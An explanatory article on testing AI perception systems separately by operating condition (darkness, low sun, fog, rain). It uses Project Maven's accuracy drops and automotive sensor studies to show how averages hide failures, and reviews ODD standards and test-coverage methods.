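# Testing AI systems across operating conditions such as darkness and daylight, and documenting where they break down

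## Why one accuracy figure hides where a system fails

Testing by operating condition means measuring how well an AI system works in each condition it may operate in, such as daylight, darkness, fog or low sun, instead of across all of them together. It matters most for software that interprets images and other sensor readings, such as programs that find pedestrians for a car's emergency brake, a runway for a landing aircraft, or tanks in satellite pictures for an intelligence analyst. Light and weather change what reaches the sensor, so the same software can do well at noon and badly at midnight. Testers try to find the conditions in which the system performs worse than the task requires, and makers then have to tell the people who drive, fly or supervise it. Most of the public evidence concerns road vehicles, but one of the clearest cases is military.

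### The Maven figures

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to apply computer vision (software that identifies objects in images) to drone video, and extended it to satellite images in 2020. OODA Loop's brief *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (29 February 2024) includes the opening scene of a long Bloomberg feature on the project by Katrina Manson, published in early 2024. On a summer evening in 2020, at Fort Liberty in North Carolina, the software picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images, soldiers confirmed the choice, and a rocket destroyed the tank.

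York (2024), citing Bloomberg in *NYT*, a Kyiv Independent article of 24 April, reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same 84% and 60% but no figure for snow. It adds that the training data came largely from deserts and that the success rate drops in other terrain. Neither account gives a date for the tests.

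Snow probably explains only part of the drop to 30%. In a 2026 interview with The Wire China, Manson said that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert did much worse when the military used them elsewhere. In the Philippines, with a green background and different objects to find, accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%, and the software failed to recognise tanks, tanks that had lost their turrets, and objects in snow. Since the scores fell about as far in the tropics as in a Ukrainian winter, unfamiliar terrain and targets may account for much of the drop. To separate the effect of weather from that of unfamiliarity, a tester would have to photograph the same tanks in the same fields with and without snow, and none of the published Maven figures comes from such a comparison.

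Comparing the 30% with the 84% also means comparing software in snow with people in unspecified conditions. York has no snow figure for the soldiers, who presumably also find a white-covered tank harder to see. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no baseline for human performance.

Later accounts deal mostly with repairs and growth. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, Bateman and Manson (2026) discuss how the military gathered new satellite images early in the Ukraine war and had its suppliers retrain the algorithms on the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. Scores recovered, though Manson doesn't say by how much. If testers measured the 30% after that retraining, snow remained a weakness. If they measured it in the first weeks of the war, the figure applies to software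 that the suppliers soon replaced. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which also gives no figures, draws on interviews with members of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps and others who worked on the system. Soldiers recalled noticing that an algorithm got worse as the weather changed and working with the developers to improve it across different conditions.

In May 2025 Whitworth, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which then produced Maven's vision models, reported 20,000 active users, an 80% improvement in the delay before a model returns its detections, and the accreditation of two models under a new scheme (*VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, 2025). These measure adoption, speed and process, and a model can improve on all of them while still failing in snow. Outsiders have few ways to find out more. Kraus (2026) notes in *How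 the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* that Maven's budget is secret and that the project has for years been exempt from freedom-of-information requests. In her conversation with Bateman in March 2026, Manson was still asking for concrete examples of where an algorithm is reliable and where it is not.

### How an average conceals a weak condition

Suppose a detector, here a program that reports whether an image contains a pedestrian, is right for 99% of daytime images and 79% of night images. A tester who collects nine day images for every night image will report

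0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 79% = 97%

while a tester who collects equal numbers will report

0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 79% = 89%.

The detector is the same in both tests. Its overall accuracy is the sum of *w* × *a* over all conditions, where *a* is its accuracy in a condition and *w* is the share of test images from that condition. Whoever assembles the test set determines the shares, and clear daylight is the easiest condition to photograph. In a thousand images from the nine-to-one set, the detector makes 9 errors among the 900 day images and 21 among the 100 night images, so the night images are a tenth of the set but account for seven tenths of the errors.

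Readers can infer little about the detector's accuracy in one condition from its overall score. If it scored 97% and a tenth of the test images were taken at night, its night accuracy could be anywhere from 70% (if it made all its mistakes at night) to 100% (if it made them all by day). If a condition supplies only 3% of the images, the detector can get every one of them wrong and still score 97% overall. Fog, snow and low sun are easily that rare in an ordinary collection of driving images.

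The average can also rank two systems in the wrong order. A second detector that is right 96% of the time both by day and by night would score 96% on the nine-to-one set, below the first detector's 97%. But at night it would make only 4 errors per hundred images, compared with 21 for the first.

If a fleet of cars meets nine day scenes for every night scene, 97% is the correct estimate of how often the detector will be right across the fleet, and an insurer might want exactly that number. But for a driver on an unlit road at night, the detector is right only 79% of the time. This is a practical concern because production cars with automatic emergency braking also tend to do worse in night tests.

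### Declared, tested and shown to work

Testers who report accuracy by condition must choose which conditions to cover. They usually start with the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the maker declares that the system is designed to work. The term comes from J3016, a vocabulary of driving automation that the engineering body SAE International first issued in January 2014. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the current version, which SAE revised in close cooperation with the International Organization for Standardization. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines the ODD in SAE's 2018 wording as the operating conditions under which a system or feature is "specifically designed to function". These can include restrictions on weather,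 place and time of day. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a defined area, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

United Nations rules on automated lane keeping and the European Union's 2022 rules on automated driving rely on the concept. Engineers have since applied it to ships, trains and farm robots, which face different hazards but also need a declared limit.

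An ODD is a statement of intent, but people often take it as a claim that the system works safely in those conditions. The *OpenODD Concept Paper* from ASAM, an association that writes standards for vehicle development and testing, first explains the ODD as the environment in which a vehicle "can drive safely" and only then gives SAE's definition. Showing that a vehicle can drive safely somewhere takes evidence, and describing that evidence requires two more terms. The *tested region* is the set of conditions in which someone has tried the system. The *operating envelope* is the set of conditions in which its measured performance meets a stated requirement, such as missing no more than 5 pedestrians in 100. The envelope always lies inside the tested region because it is based on measurements, but the maker chooses the ODD and can include conditions that no one has tested.

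The conditions a maker tests can differ from the operational design domain (ODD) it declares, even for a daylight-only shuttle like Standardland's. Daylight includes winter afternoons when the sun is just above the road, and Hawkins warns in *Defining the operating environment*, University of York guidance for vehicle makers, that cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles. If the maker tested only around midday, it has no evidence to support its declaration for low sun, which is still part of the ODD. Engineers may also have good reason to test outside the ODD, for example by running the same shuttle on a closed track after dark to learn how it fails if it is still out when night falls.

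Or the maker may declare daytime drizzle, test in it, and find that the shuttle misses 10 pedestrians in 100 when the requirement allows 5. Drizzle is then in the ODD and the tested region but outside the operating envelope. Hawkins advises restricting the declared conditions further in such cases. The maker could also improve the system and measure again.

A system may also work in conditions where nobody has tested it. ASAM's paper mentions a motorway system whose ODD allows only dry conditions. The system might handle a light shower perfectly well, but if nobody has tried it, the shower lies outside the ODD and the tested region, and therefore outside the operating envelope. An owner who switches it on in the rain and arrives safely has learned that it worked once, but not how often it fails.

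Maven fared worse in the Philippines, where it was used outside the terrain in which it had proved good enough. Its retraining for Ukraine shows that an operating envelope applies to only one version of the software. New training data can widen the envelope in snow but might narrow it elsewhere, which no one will know before testing, while the declared operational design domain (ODD) stays the same.

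Hawkins also points out that a condition missing from the ODD description may be left out of the safety work altogether. Sea spray is a likely example, because a list written for desert surveillance would probably omit it. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that spray on the lens of a small drone boat could at times interrupt an algorithm's tracking of another vessel.

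### Terms and units

A *perception system* turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead, moving left". A *decision system* uses that description to act or to advise. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* distinguishes Maven's target-recognition models, which are perception systems, from the Maven Smart System, a software platform that uses those models and many other data feeds to help officers choose and order strikes. Darkness and fog mainly degrade perception, and even a faultless decision system will not brake for a pedestrian the perception system has missed.

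A perception system can fail to report an object that is present (a *missed detection*, or false negative) or report one that is not there (a *false alarm*, or false positive). "Accuracy" can refer to either kind of error or to a mixture, which may explain two seemingly conflicting accounts of Maven's early performance. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites about 80% accuracy at identifying people, vehicles and buildings a week into combat trials. Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong in its early deployment in Somalia. Both could be true even of the same software. If 100 vehicles are present and a detector finds 80 of them but also reports 100 that do not exist, it has found 80% of the vehicles, and 56% of its reports are false. Neither source explains how detections were counted, so this is only one possible explanation.

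*Detection distance* is how far away an object is when the system first reports it. On a dry road, a car that brakes at 8 metres per second squared after a delay of half a second needs about 19 metres to stop from 50 km/h and about 62 metres from 100 km/h. If the system first reports a pedestrian at 40 metres, that counts as a correct detection at either speed, but the car stops in time only from 50 km/h.

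The standard lists of conditions are long, but light, fog and rain come up often, and each can be measured on a physical scale. The values below are approximate.

| Condition variable | Unit | Typical values |
|---|---|---|
| Illuminance | lux | direct sun 100,000; overcast day 1,000 to 10,000; lit street 5 to 20; full moon 0.1 to 0.3 |
| Visibility distance | metres | clear air above 10,000; fog below 1,000; very dense fog below 50 |
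| Rainfall rate | millimetres per hour | light below 2.5; moderate 2.5 to 10; heavy above 10 |

Illuminance is the amount of visible light that falls on a surface. It does not measure glare, which depends on where the light comes from. Meteorologists define visibility distance as the length of air that weakens a beam of light to 5% of its original strength. Rainfall rate is the depth of water that would collect on level ground in an hour if none drained away. One millimetre of rain is one litre per square metre.

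"Night" in a test report may mean 20 lux under street lamps or 0.2 lux under a full moon, a hundredfold difference. A single score for night can hide a failure on unlit roads, just as a single score for all images can hide a failure at night.

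## How darkness, glare, fog and rain make perception fail

In automatic emergency braking, light from a pedestrian passes through the air and a lens, a sensor turns it into numbers, a neural network detects a person in those numbers, tracking software links the detection to earlier ones, and a decision system brakes. Bad light and weather mostly degrade the first two steps, and the resulting errors carry through to the later ones. The camera itself still works in these conditions. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, class dead pixels as faults in the strict sense and weather as a performance limitation. The safety standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers the limits of systems that work as designed.

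### Darkness

Light arrives as photons, at random moments. If a pixel collects *N* photons on average, the count varies from one exposure to the next by about √*N*, so the signal-to-noise ratio is *N*/√*N* = √*N*. The hundredfold difference in light between a lit street and a moonlit road therefore becomes a tenfold difference in signal-to-noise ratio. Cooling or better electronics can reduce the sensor's own noise, but as *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) explains, they cannot remove this variation in the light itself.

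Suppose a pedestrian's coat reflects 20% more light than the road behind it. At 400 photons per pixel, the difference is 80 photons, against noise of 20. At 4 photons, the difference is 0.8, against noise of 2, which is too small to detect reliably from a single pixel. A network can pool pixels, and averaging *k* of them improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √*k*. A nearby pedestrian covers many pixels and stays detectable, while a distant one disappears, so darkness first shortens the detection distance. Headlamps make this worse because their light spreads out, so a pedestrian at 80 metres receives a quarter of the light that reaches one at 40 metres. Reflective clothing returns more of that light, but braking systems do not always respond well to such clothing.

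A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs anything that moves. If one pixel of a camera covers 2 centimetres at a distance of 20 metres, a cyclist crossing there at 5 metres per second moves 17 centimetres, or about 8 pixels, during an exposure of a thirtieth of a second. Cutting the exposure to a tenth of that time reduces the blur to less than a pixel, but also cuts the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about three. *Robust Scene Inference under Noise-Blur Dual Corruptions* (2022) treats noise and blur as two ends of one scale, with exposure time determining the position on it.

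In dim light, there may be no exposure setting that avoids both blur and noise. *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses* (2025) estimates that in a bright office, at 500 lux, more than half the images from a small head-worn camera would be blurred or have a signal-to-noise ratio below 10. At 50 lux, typical of a family room, almost all would be badly degraded. These figures don't carry over directly to a car, which has room for a larger lens and moves differently from a head, but a lit street is darker than that family room.

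### Glare

Once a camera pixel is full, or saturated, it records anything brighter as the same white. A pixel that fills at 10,000 electrons and has a noise floor of 2 electrons can cover a brightness ratio of 5,000 to 1 in one exposure, which is its *dynamic range*. A road in direct sun at 100,000 lux and the inside of a tunnel at 10 lux differ by 10,000 to 1, and light and dark surfaces widen that range further. Any single exposure therefore loses detail in either the brightest or the darkest areas. Low sun straight ahead also scatters inside the lens and windscreen, washing out parts of the image that have not saturated.

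Cameras can combine a short exposure for the bright areas with a long one for the shadows, but objects move between the two shots. Using only short exposures brings back the noise. *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026) describes the choice of exposures as a trade-off among sharp motion, low noise, shadow detail and intact highlights.

Glare has been measured less than it seems. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) tested how well detectors recognised a stop sign in simulated driving scenes, and reported that fog and low sun altitude reduced recognition most. But the lowest sun position in their first set of 972 scenes was 10 degrees below the horizon, which is night, so their result for "low sun" is mainly evidence about darkness.

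### Fog

Fog reduces the contrast between an object and its background exponentially:

C = C₀ exp(−βd)

Here C₀ is the contrast close up, *d* is the distance, and β is the extinction coefficient, which measures how strongly the fog removes light per metre. Visibility is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is ln(20)/β, or about 3/β. Fog with β = 0.06 per metre has a visibility of 50 metres, and 30% of the contrast remains at 20 metres, 9% at 40 metres and less than 1% at 80 metres. The droplets also scatter other light into the camera. A longer exposure doesn't restore the contrast because it brightens the fog as much as the pedestrian.

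Lidar times the echoes of laser pulses, so its light must pass through the fog twice. At 40 metres in the same fog, exp(−2 × 0.06 × 40), or 0.8%, of the pulse's strength survives the round trip, before counting the usual loss with distance. Nearby droplets also send back echoes, and where these are stronger than the echo from a car, the lidar records a point in mid-air. In the fog simulated for *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026), lidar returned almost nothing from beyond about 36 metres when visibility was 50 metres.

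Sources disagree on whether fog impairs cameras or lidar more. Panwar and colleagues name the camera, while the review *4D mmWave Radar for Sensing Enhancement in Adverse Environments* (2025) names lidar. The answer probably depends on the distance and on how the software handles weak echoes. *Fog-FWL* (2026) provides recordings of the full echo, which researchers can use to try to recover objects hidden by fog, but it does not yet include natural fog.

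Fog barely affects radar. Radar's radio waves are about 4 millimetres long, and fog droplets, at roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre, are far too small to scatter them much. Thermal cameras, which record the heat that objects give off, are less certain to work in fog. They use wavelengths of 8 to 14 thousandths of a millimetre, within the range of droplet sizes, so their advantage over ordinary cameras should vary with the kind of fog. According to the review *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles*, the manufacturer Teledyne FLIR says its Tura camera detects people and animals in complete darkness, fog and bright sunlight. Buyers need independent tests of such claims, and the French research institute Cerema has a chamber where these can be done. *Analysis of Thermal Imaging Performance under Extreme Foggy Conditions* reports a test there of a pedestrian detector on thermal images.

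### Rain

Raindrops scatter light on its way to the camera. Rain also leaves droplets on the lens and reflections on the road, according to earlier work cited by Pettersen and Zhu in *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles in Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026). In *The Impact of Rain on Image Quality From Sensors* (2025), researchers at the University of Galway and the car supplier Valeo measured the quality of images before any network had processed them. In rain of 38 millimetres per hour, the signal-to-noise ratio fell by 45% at 40 metres, and contrast by as much as 70% at 30 metres.

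The most direct comparison of sensors comes from a test track in Virginia, where towers spray artificial rain. The National Surface Transportation Safety Center for Excellence's *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate* (2024) used a car and a dummy pedestrian as targets, at average rainfall rates of 21 and 40 millimetres per hour. Lidar lost about 1% of its detection range for every millimetre per hour of rain. At the higher rate, two ordinary cameras lost at least 60%, while a camera with its own driver-assistance software lost 20%. Radar lost about 20% of its range for the car and more for the dummy, which reflects radio waves more weakly. Raindrops are often a millimetre or more across, close enough to radar's wavelength to scatter the radio waves, which helps explain why rain shortens radar's range when fog hardly does.

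Both rates count as heavy rain, so we can learn little about drizzle from the test. Artificial rain may also differ from natural rain in drop size and wind. The Met Office and National Physical Laboratory's *Assessing the ODD of AV perception sensors with confidence* (2024) uses about two years of measurements taken in natural weather at Cardington in England, where cameras, lidars and radars recorded fixed targets next to weather instruments.

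### The sensors compared

| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar | Thermal camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | noise or blur | supplies its own light | supplies its own radio waves | needs no visible light |
| Low sun | saturation and stray light | some added noise | unaffected | little affected |
| Fog, 50 m visibility | 9% of contrast left at 40 m | almost no echoes beyond 36 m (simulated) | almost unaffected | depends on droplet size |
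| Rain, 40 mm/h | range down 20% to over 60% | range down about 40% | range down about 20% for a car | no comparable figure |
| Detail | very high | high | low | limited |

Published ratings of sensors in bad weather are often coarse. *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) gives lidar one rating, "poor," for all adverse weather, while *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) rates it medium in rain and poor in fog. Separate ratings are more useful to testers, who need to know which kind of weather to try first.

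Radar has failures of its own that have little to do with weather. Possenti and colleagues list interference between radars and reflections that produce ghost objects. Radar also provides too little detail to classify objects well, so it cannot simply replace the camera.

### Cameras alone, or several sensors

One argument for relying on cameras alone is that traffic signs, lane markings and signal colours are designed for human sight, and only cameras detect them well. Cameras are also cheap, while every added sensor needs calibration and the software has to resolve any conflict between sensors. In fog, a car with only cameras can slow down as a careful driver would, provided it detects that its view is poor. Crashes in poor visibility involving Tesla, the best-known maker to rely on cameras, cast doubt on whether cars can detect this.

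There is evidence that a bad sensor can worsen the results from good ones. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, scored detectors on recordings from real roads by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed detections and false alarms. When snow, rain or fog covered the whole camera image, adding the camera lowered one lidar-and-radar system's score from 59.0 to 55.6 and a second system's from 38.8 to 25.4. The same could happen with any sensor whose readings the software weights too heavily.

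Sensors are combined because they fail for different physical reasons. Lidar and radar still work in darkness, and radar still works in fog. In recordings used by Park and colleagues, covering weather from clear to heavy snow, adding lidar to one camera-and-radar system raised its score from 41.5 to 66.4. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) reports that a lidar-and-camera system scored only about 33 in fog, while a radar-and-camera system reached about 65 in foggy scenes with few road users. In closed-track tests of five vehicles, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) found that rain and ice still caused problems for systems with radar and cameras, but less consistently than for the camera-only system.

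In FogDrive's simulated scenes, adding radar to a system with camera and lidar improved results by only about one point, and the gain was smallest in the densest fog. The radar faced forwards and covered fewer than half of the vehicles the system had to detect, which probably limited the gain.

On balance, the evidence favours using several sensors in a system that must work in fog or on unlit roads. The harm that Park and colleagues measured seems to come from combining sensors carelessly. When they trained the software to estimate which parts of the image were usable and give less weight to the rest, the first system's score with a covered camera returned to 59.0. With a partly covered camera it rose to 82.1, above the 78.4 it had reached without any camera.

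Their scores can be used to compare sensors within one weather condition, but not to compare conditions. The first system, without the camera, scored 76.8 in normal weather and 89.7 in fog. Fog does not help lidar, so the foggy recordings presumably contain easier scenes. Measuring the effect of fog would require the same scenes in both conditions.

### Too little signal, or a network that misreads it

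A detector can miss a pedestrian at night because too few photons reached the sensor. It can also miss one who is plainly visible in the image, for example because night images were rare in its training. The first problem calls for more light, another sensor or a lower speed, and the second for more training data.

Panwar and colleagues rendered identical scenes with and without fog. On a scale from 0 to 1, a detector trained only on clear images scored 0.692 on clear scenes and 0.272 in dense fog. The same type of detector trained on dense fog scored 0.647 in dense fog. Retraining therefore recovered almost nine tenths of the loss, so most of the loss came from the network's training rather than from information missing in the images. In light and moderate fog, retraining recovered all of the loss.

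In real fog, the sensor would probably account for more of the loss. The simulated fog comes from a formula that fades a clean image but omits photon noise, so faint outlines survive that a real camera might lose. The experiment also covers only vehicles, which are larger than pedestrians.

In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave five detectors the same images from the Virginia track and estimated how far away each could reliably find a red car. They multiplied the detector's confidence by how well its box fitted the car, found the greatest distance at which this score was likely to exceed a threshold, and averaged the result over many thresholds. In clear daylight, Deformable DETR did best, at 105 metres, and GLIP did worst, at 60. On a rainy night, GLIP did best, at 37 metres, while Deformable DETR reached only 4. Because every detector received the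 same images, the sensor cannot explain the difference between 37 and 4 metres, though it might explain why no detector did better than 37.

More light did not always help either. On the rainy night, streetlights increased the detection distance for the car with four of the five detectors but reduced it for the dummy pedestrian with all five, perhaps because the lamps brightened the wet background as much as the dummy. The study has no clear night for comparison, and it gives the rainfall as 64 millimetres per hour in one place and as 20 and 40 in another, so its results don't show how much of the loss is due to darkness alone.

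A tester who finds a condition in which the system performs poorly can start by measuring the target's contrast and noise in the raw image, as the Galway researchers did. If the target does not stand out from the noise even when averaged over its whole area, the sensor is the limit. If it does stand out, the tester can run other detectors on the same recording or ask a person to find the object in it. If any of them finds it, the recording contained enough information, but if all of them fail, that is weaker evidence that the information was missing, since they may share a weakness.

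In darkness, a tester can check whether image noise is making the detector miss a dummy by photographing the motionless scene 25 times and averaging the images, which improves the signal-to-noise ratio fivefold. If the detector finds the dummy only in the averaged image, noise was the problem. If it still misses a dummy that is now clearly visible, the network needs improvement.

Making images look better to people is a poor substitute for these checks. When Panwar and colleagues cleaned up images of dense fog with a 2009 method that needs no training, the detector's score rose from 0.272 to 0.438. A modern network produced images much closer to the clear originals, but detection was slightly worse than with the 2009 method.

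### From flickering detections to braking

A car's tracking software usually waits for several detections that agree before braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. If a detector finds a pedestrian in 90% of images, and misses are independent, it finds the pedestrian in five images in a row 59% of the time. At 70% per image, this falls to 17%. In practice misses cluster, but the example shows how a moderate drop in the detection rate per image can delay braking by a long time.

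Detection confidence also tends to fluctuate at a distance. Jiang and colleagues show a detector tracking a car on a motorway, with confidence that stays at or above 0.90 at close range but briefly drops to as low as 0.24 at long range. With a threshold of 0.4, the detector would repeatedly lose and regain the car ahead. Vassilev and colleagues warn that such a drop could make the decision system stop braking after it has started. Their test therefore requires the average confidence of five detectors to reach 0.75, and stay at least that high, before the car comes within stopping distance of the sign.

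### How far ahead the system must see

The distance a car needs to stop is

d = vt + v²/2a

where *v* is the speed in metres per second, *t* the delay before braking starts and *a* the deceleration. Solving for *v* gives the highest speed from which the car can stop within its detection distance:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the results are as follows. The wet-road column assumes half the dry-road deceleration.

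| Detection distance | Dry road, 8 m/s² | Wet road, 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 115 km/h | 84 km/h |
| 30 m | 66 km/h | 49 km/h |
| 15 m | 43 km/h | 33 km/h |

Rain lowers the safe speed by both reducing visibility and lengthening the stopping distance. Vassilev and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 48 km/h, with a one-second delay before braking, needs 25.8 metres to stop on dry asphalt and 50.7 metres on a slippery wet surface. They still used the dry-road distance as the pass mark in simulated rain, which makes the test lenient in those scenes.

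Half a second is also optimistic, since the average reaction times cited for automated vehicles in California are 0.82 to 0.93 seconds. With a delay of 0.9 seconds and a detection distance of 30 metres, a vehicle can stop in time on a dry road only at 57 km/h or less.

How far away a detector can reliably recognise something depends as much on the object as on the weather. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, Grounding DINO reliably detected the car out to an average of 93 metres in clear daylight and 30 metres on the rainy night. For the dummy pedestrian, the averages were 22 and 14 metres. To stop within 14 metres on a wet road, a vehicle can be travelling at no more than about 32 km/h.

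The operating envelope depends on the task as well as the model. A shuttle limited to 40 km/h can stop in about 13 metres on a dry road, so a detector that detects objects 30 metres ahead leaves a comfortable margin. A car at 130 km/h needs about 100 metres, so the same detector in the same weather is well outside its envelope. An analyst searching satellite pictures for tanks doesn't have to react within a stopping distance, and can sometimes wait for a clearer image.

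## Turning conditions into variables and checking test coverage

To measure how far a car can detect objects at night, testers define night by light level rather than clock time, because 9 p.m. is light in June and dark in December. Light level is a *condition variable*, a property of the surroundings that an instrument can measure. Testers divide each variable's range into bands. A combination of bands from different variables, such as 1 to 10 lux with light rain, is a *cell*. *Coverage* is the share of relevant cells with at least one test.

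### From "night" to lux

BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), usually called PAS 1883, gives a measure for each kind of light and weather and suggests bands for most of them.

| Condition | Measure | Bands |
|---|---|---|
| Light | lux | day above 2,000; low ambient light 1 to 2,000; night below 1 |
| Sun | degrees above the horizon; direction | in front, behind, left or right |
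| Cloud | eighths of the sky | clear 0 to 1; partly cloudy 1 to 7; overcast 8 |
| Rain | mm per hour | light below 2.5; moderate to 7.6; heavy to 50; violent to 100; cloudburst above 100 |
| Snow | visibility | light above 1 km; moderate 0.5 to 1 km; heavy below 0.5 km |
| Fog | visibility distance in metres | none |
| Wind | metres per second, average and gust | 13 steps, from calm to hurricane force |

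By these figures, a lit street at midnight, at 5 to 20 lux, falls in the same band as a dull winter afternoon at 1,500 lux rather than counting as night. Light varies by a factor of 2,000 within that band, so at a fixed exposure a camera's signal-to-noise ratio varies by a factor of about 45. A tester who ran one test per band could choose the winter afternoon and never test the system under street lighting. Bands that each span a factor of ten would work better, because the signal-to-noise ratio would vary only about threefold within each.

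Rain poses a different problem because its rate depends on the averaging period. If rain falls at 60 millimetres per hour for five minutes and the rest of the hour is dry, the hourly average is 5 millimetres per hour, which is moderate rain, but a car driving during those five minutes meets violent rain. BSI therefore requires anyone who states a rainfall limit to state the period and area over which the rate is averaged.

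One of BSI's examples comes from the Capri project, which trialled automated vehicles in the Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park. Its ODD allowed wind up to 15 metres per second and rain up to 10 millimetres per hour. That rain limit is slightly above the bottom of the heavy band on BSI's scale, so none of the scale's category names could have expressed it. The ODD had no entry for fog, and for light it allowed day, night, cloudiness and artificial illumination, which covers everything from noon sun to an unlit path.

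Leaving out detail makes an ODD wider. Under BSI's rules, a maker that declares a broad category accepts everything in it, so declaring "rain" includes cloudbursts.

A maker can derive an operating limit by comparing what the task requires with what the sensors deliver. In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri start from the United Nations rules on automated lane keeping, which they read as requiring a detection range of at least 150 metres at 130 km/h. In a simulator, a camera's range was 204.8 metres in full sun and 135.0 metres at night, so they excluded night driving at 130 km/h for a car with only a camera. Adding a lidar raised the night range to 193.4 metres, which meets the requirement.

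The simulated night had no light source, and two measurements can't show the illuminance at which the range drops below 150 metres. The exclusion may therefore rule out lit motorways where the camera would have been good enough. A lower speed limit at night might also have satisfied the rules. The standards allow such conditional limits, and BSI's example is a vehicle that may drive at 70 mph in dry weather and 40 mph in rain.

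The French transport ministry's guidance, DGITM's *First principles for the definition of the ODD* (2022), adds that the system, or equipment outside the vehicle that reports to it, must be able to measure and observe any variable on the list. For example, a rainfall limit of 10 millimetres per hour is of little use if the car can't distinguish 8 millimetres per hour from 12.

### Where the standards stand

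The international standard ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), has replaced PAS 1883 as the main reference and draws on its content. In March 2025, BSI reissued PAS 1883 as *Operational design domain. Implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023. Guide* (2025), a guide to the ISO standard, and removed the content that the standard had superseded. The bands in the table above come from the 2020 edition of PAS 1883.

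ISO keeps BSI's division into scenery, environmental conditions and moving elements. Its weather section covers air temperature, wind, rain and snow, and separate sections cover airborne particles and illumination. BSI mentioned temperature only as something a maker may consider. ISO uses the same limit as BSI for light rain, 2.5 millimetres per hour. In its example, a vehicle that can handle only light rain must have that figure in its ODD. ISO requires testers to analyse coverage by comparing the set of test scenarios with the declared ODD, but it leaves basic test procedures out of its scope.

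The third document, OpenODD, defines how to write the conditions of an ODD, and the rules that include or exclude them, in files that programs can read. ASAM (2025) released version 1.0.0 on 3 April 2025, and it is still the current version. OpenODD doesn't specify how much rain counts as heavy. Once a maker has written "rain below 2.5 mm/h" in such a file, a program can sort thousands of recorded tests into those inside the ODD and those outside it, a task that is tedious and error-prone by hand.

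### What EASA asks of machine learning

Aviation has gone further towards asking how much testing is enough. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper, most recently in April 2024. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center, DLR, 2026) quotes the concept paper as requiring "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set" and describes this as a mandate. "Mandate" is too strong, because EASA labels the concept paper's means of compliance "anticipated". The concept paper also sets no figure for how much coverage is sufficient.

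EASA asks for test data that are complete and representative. Data are complete if they span the combinations of conditions in the ODD, and representative if each condition is as common in the data as the developer expects it to be in operation. These requirements conflict because a test set that matches ordinary flying contains very few examples of rare conditions, while one that includes every combination equally overrepresents them.

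A companion paper from the same group proposes a way to measure representativeness. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, first tried the chi-squared test, a standard check of whether data fit an expected distribution, and found it unsuitable for very large data sets, where even trivial differences become statistically significant. For single variables they turned to the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

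D = Σ P ln(P/Q)

Here P is the share of cases a band should have, Q is the share it has in the data, and the sum runs over all bands of one variable. A perfect match gives zero. The group proposes rating values below 0.05 as excellent and values from 0.05 to 0.15 as good.

A test set can earn a high grade on this scale even if it has too few images of a rare condition, or none. If night should supply 10% of the images but supplies only 4%, D is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.96) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.04), or 0.034, which counts as excellent. If fog should supply 1% and the data contain no fog, D is about 0.08, using the small floor value that the group assigns to empty bands. That still counts as good. A high grade for representativeness therefore can't replace a check of completeness.

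The group also recommends establishing representativeness before completeness, because adding data to correct the distribution would invalidate an earlier completeness check. The reverse order seems better, because adding tests can never empty a filled cell, whereas filling rare cells does disturb the distribution. A simpler solution might be to keep two test sets, one that fills the cells and one that mirrors ordinary use.

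### Why nobody can test every combination

Suppose a tester chooses ten variables with four bands each, which gives 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, cells. At ten minutes per test on a track, testing each cell once would take 20 years around the clock. A simulator that takes one second per test would finish in 12 days. With fifteen variables, the same simulator would take 34 years, and the tests would have to be repeated for each new version of the software.

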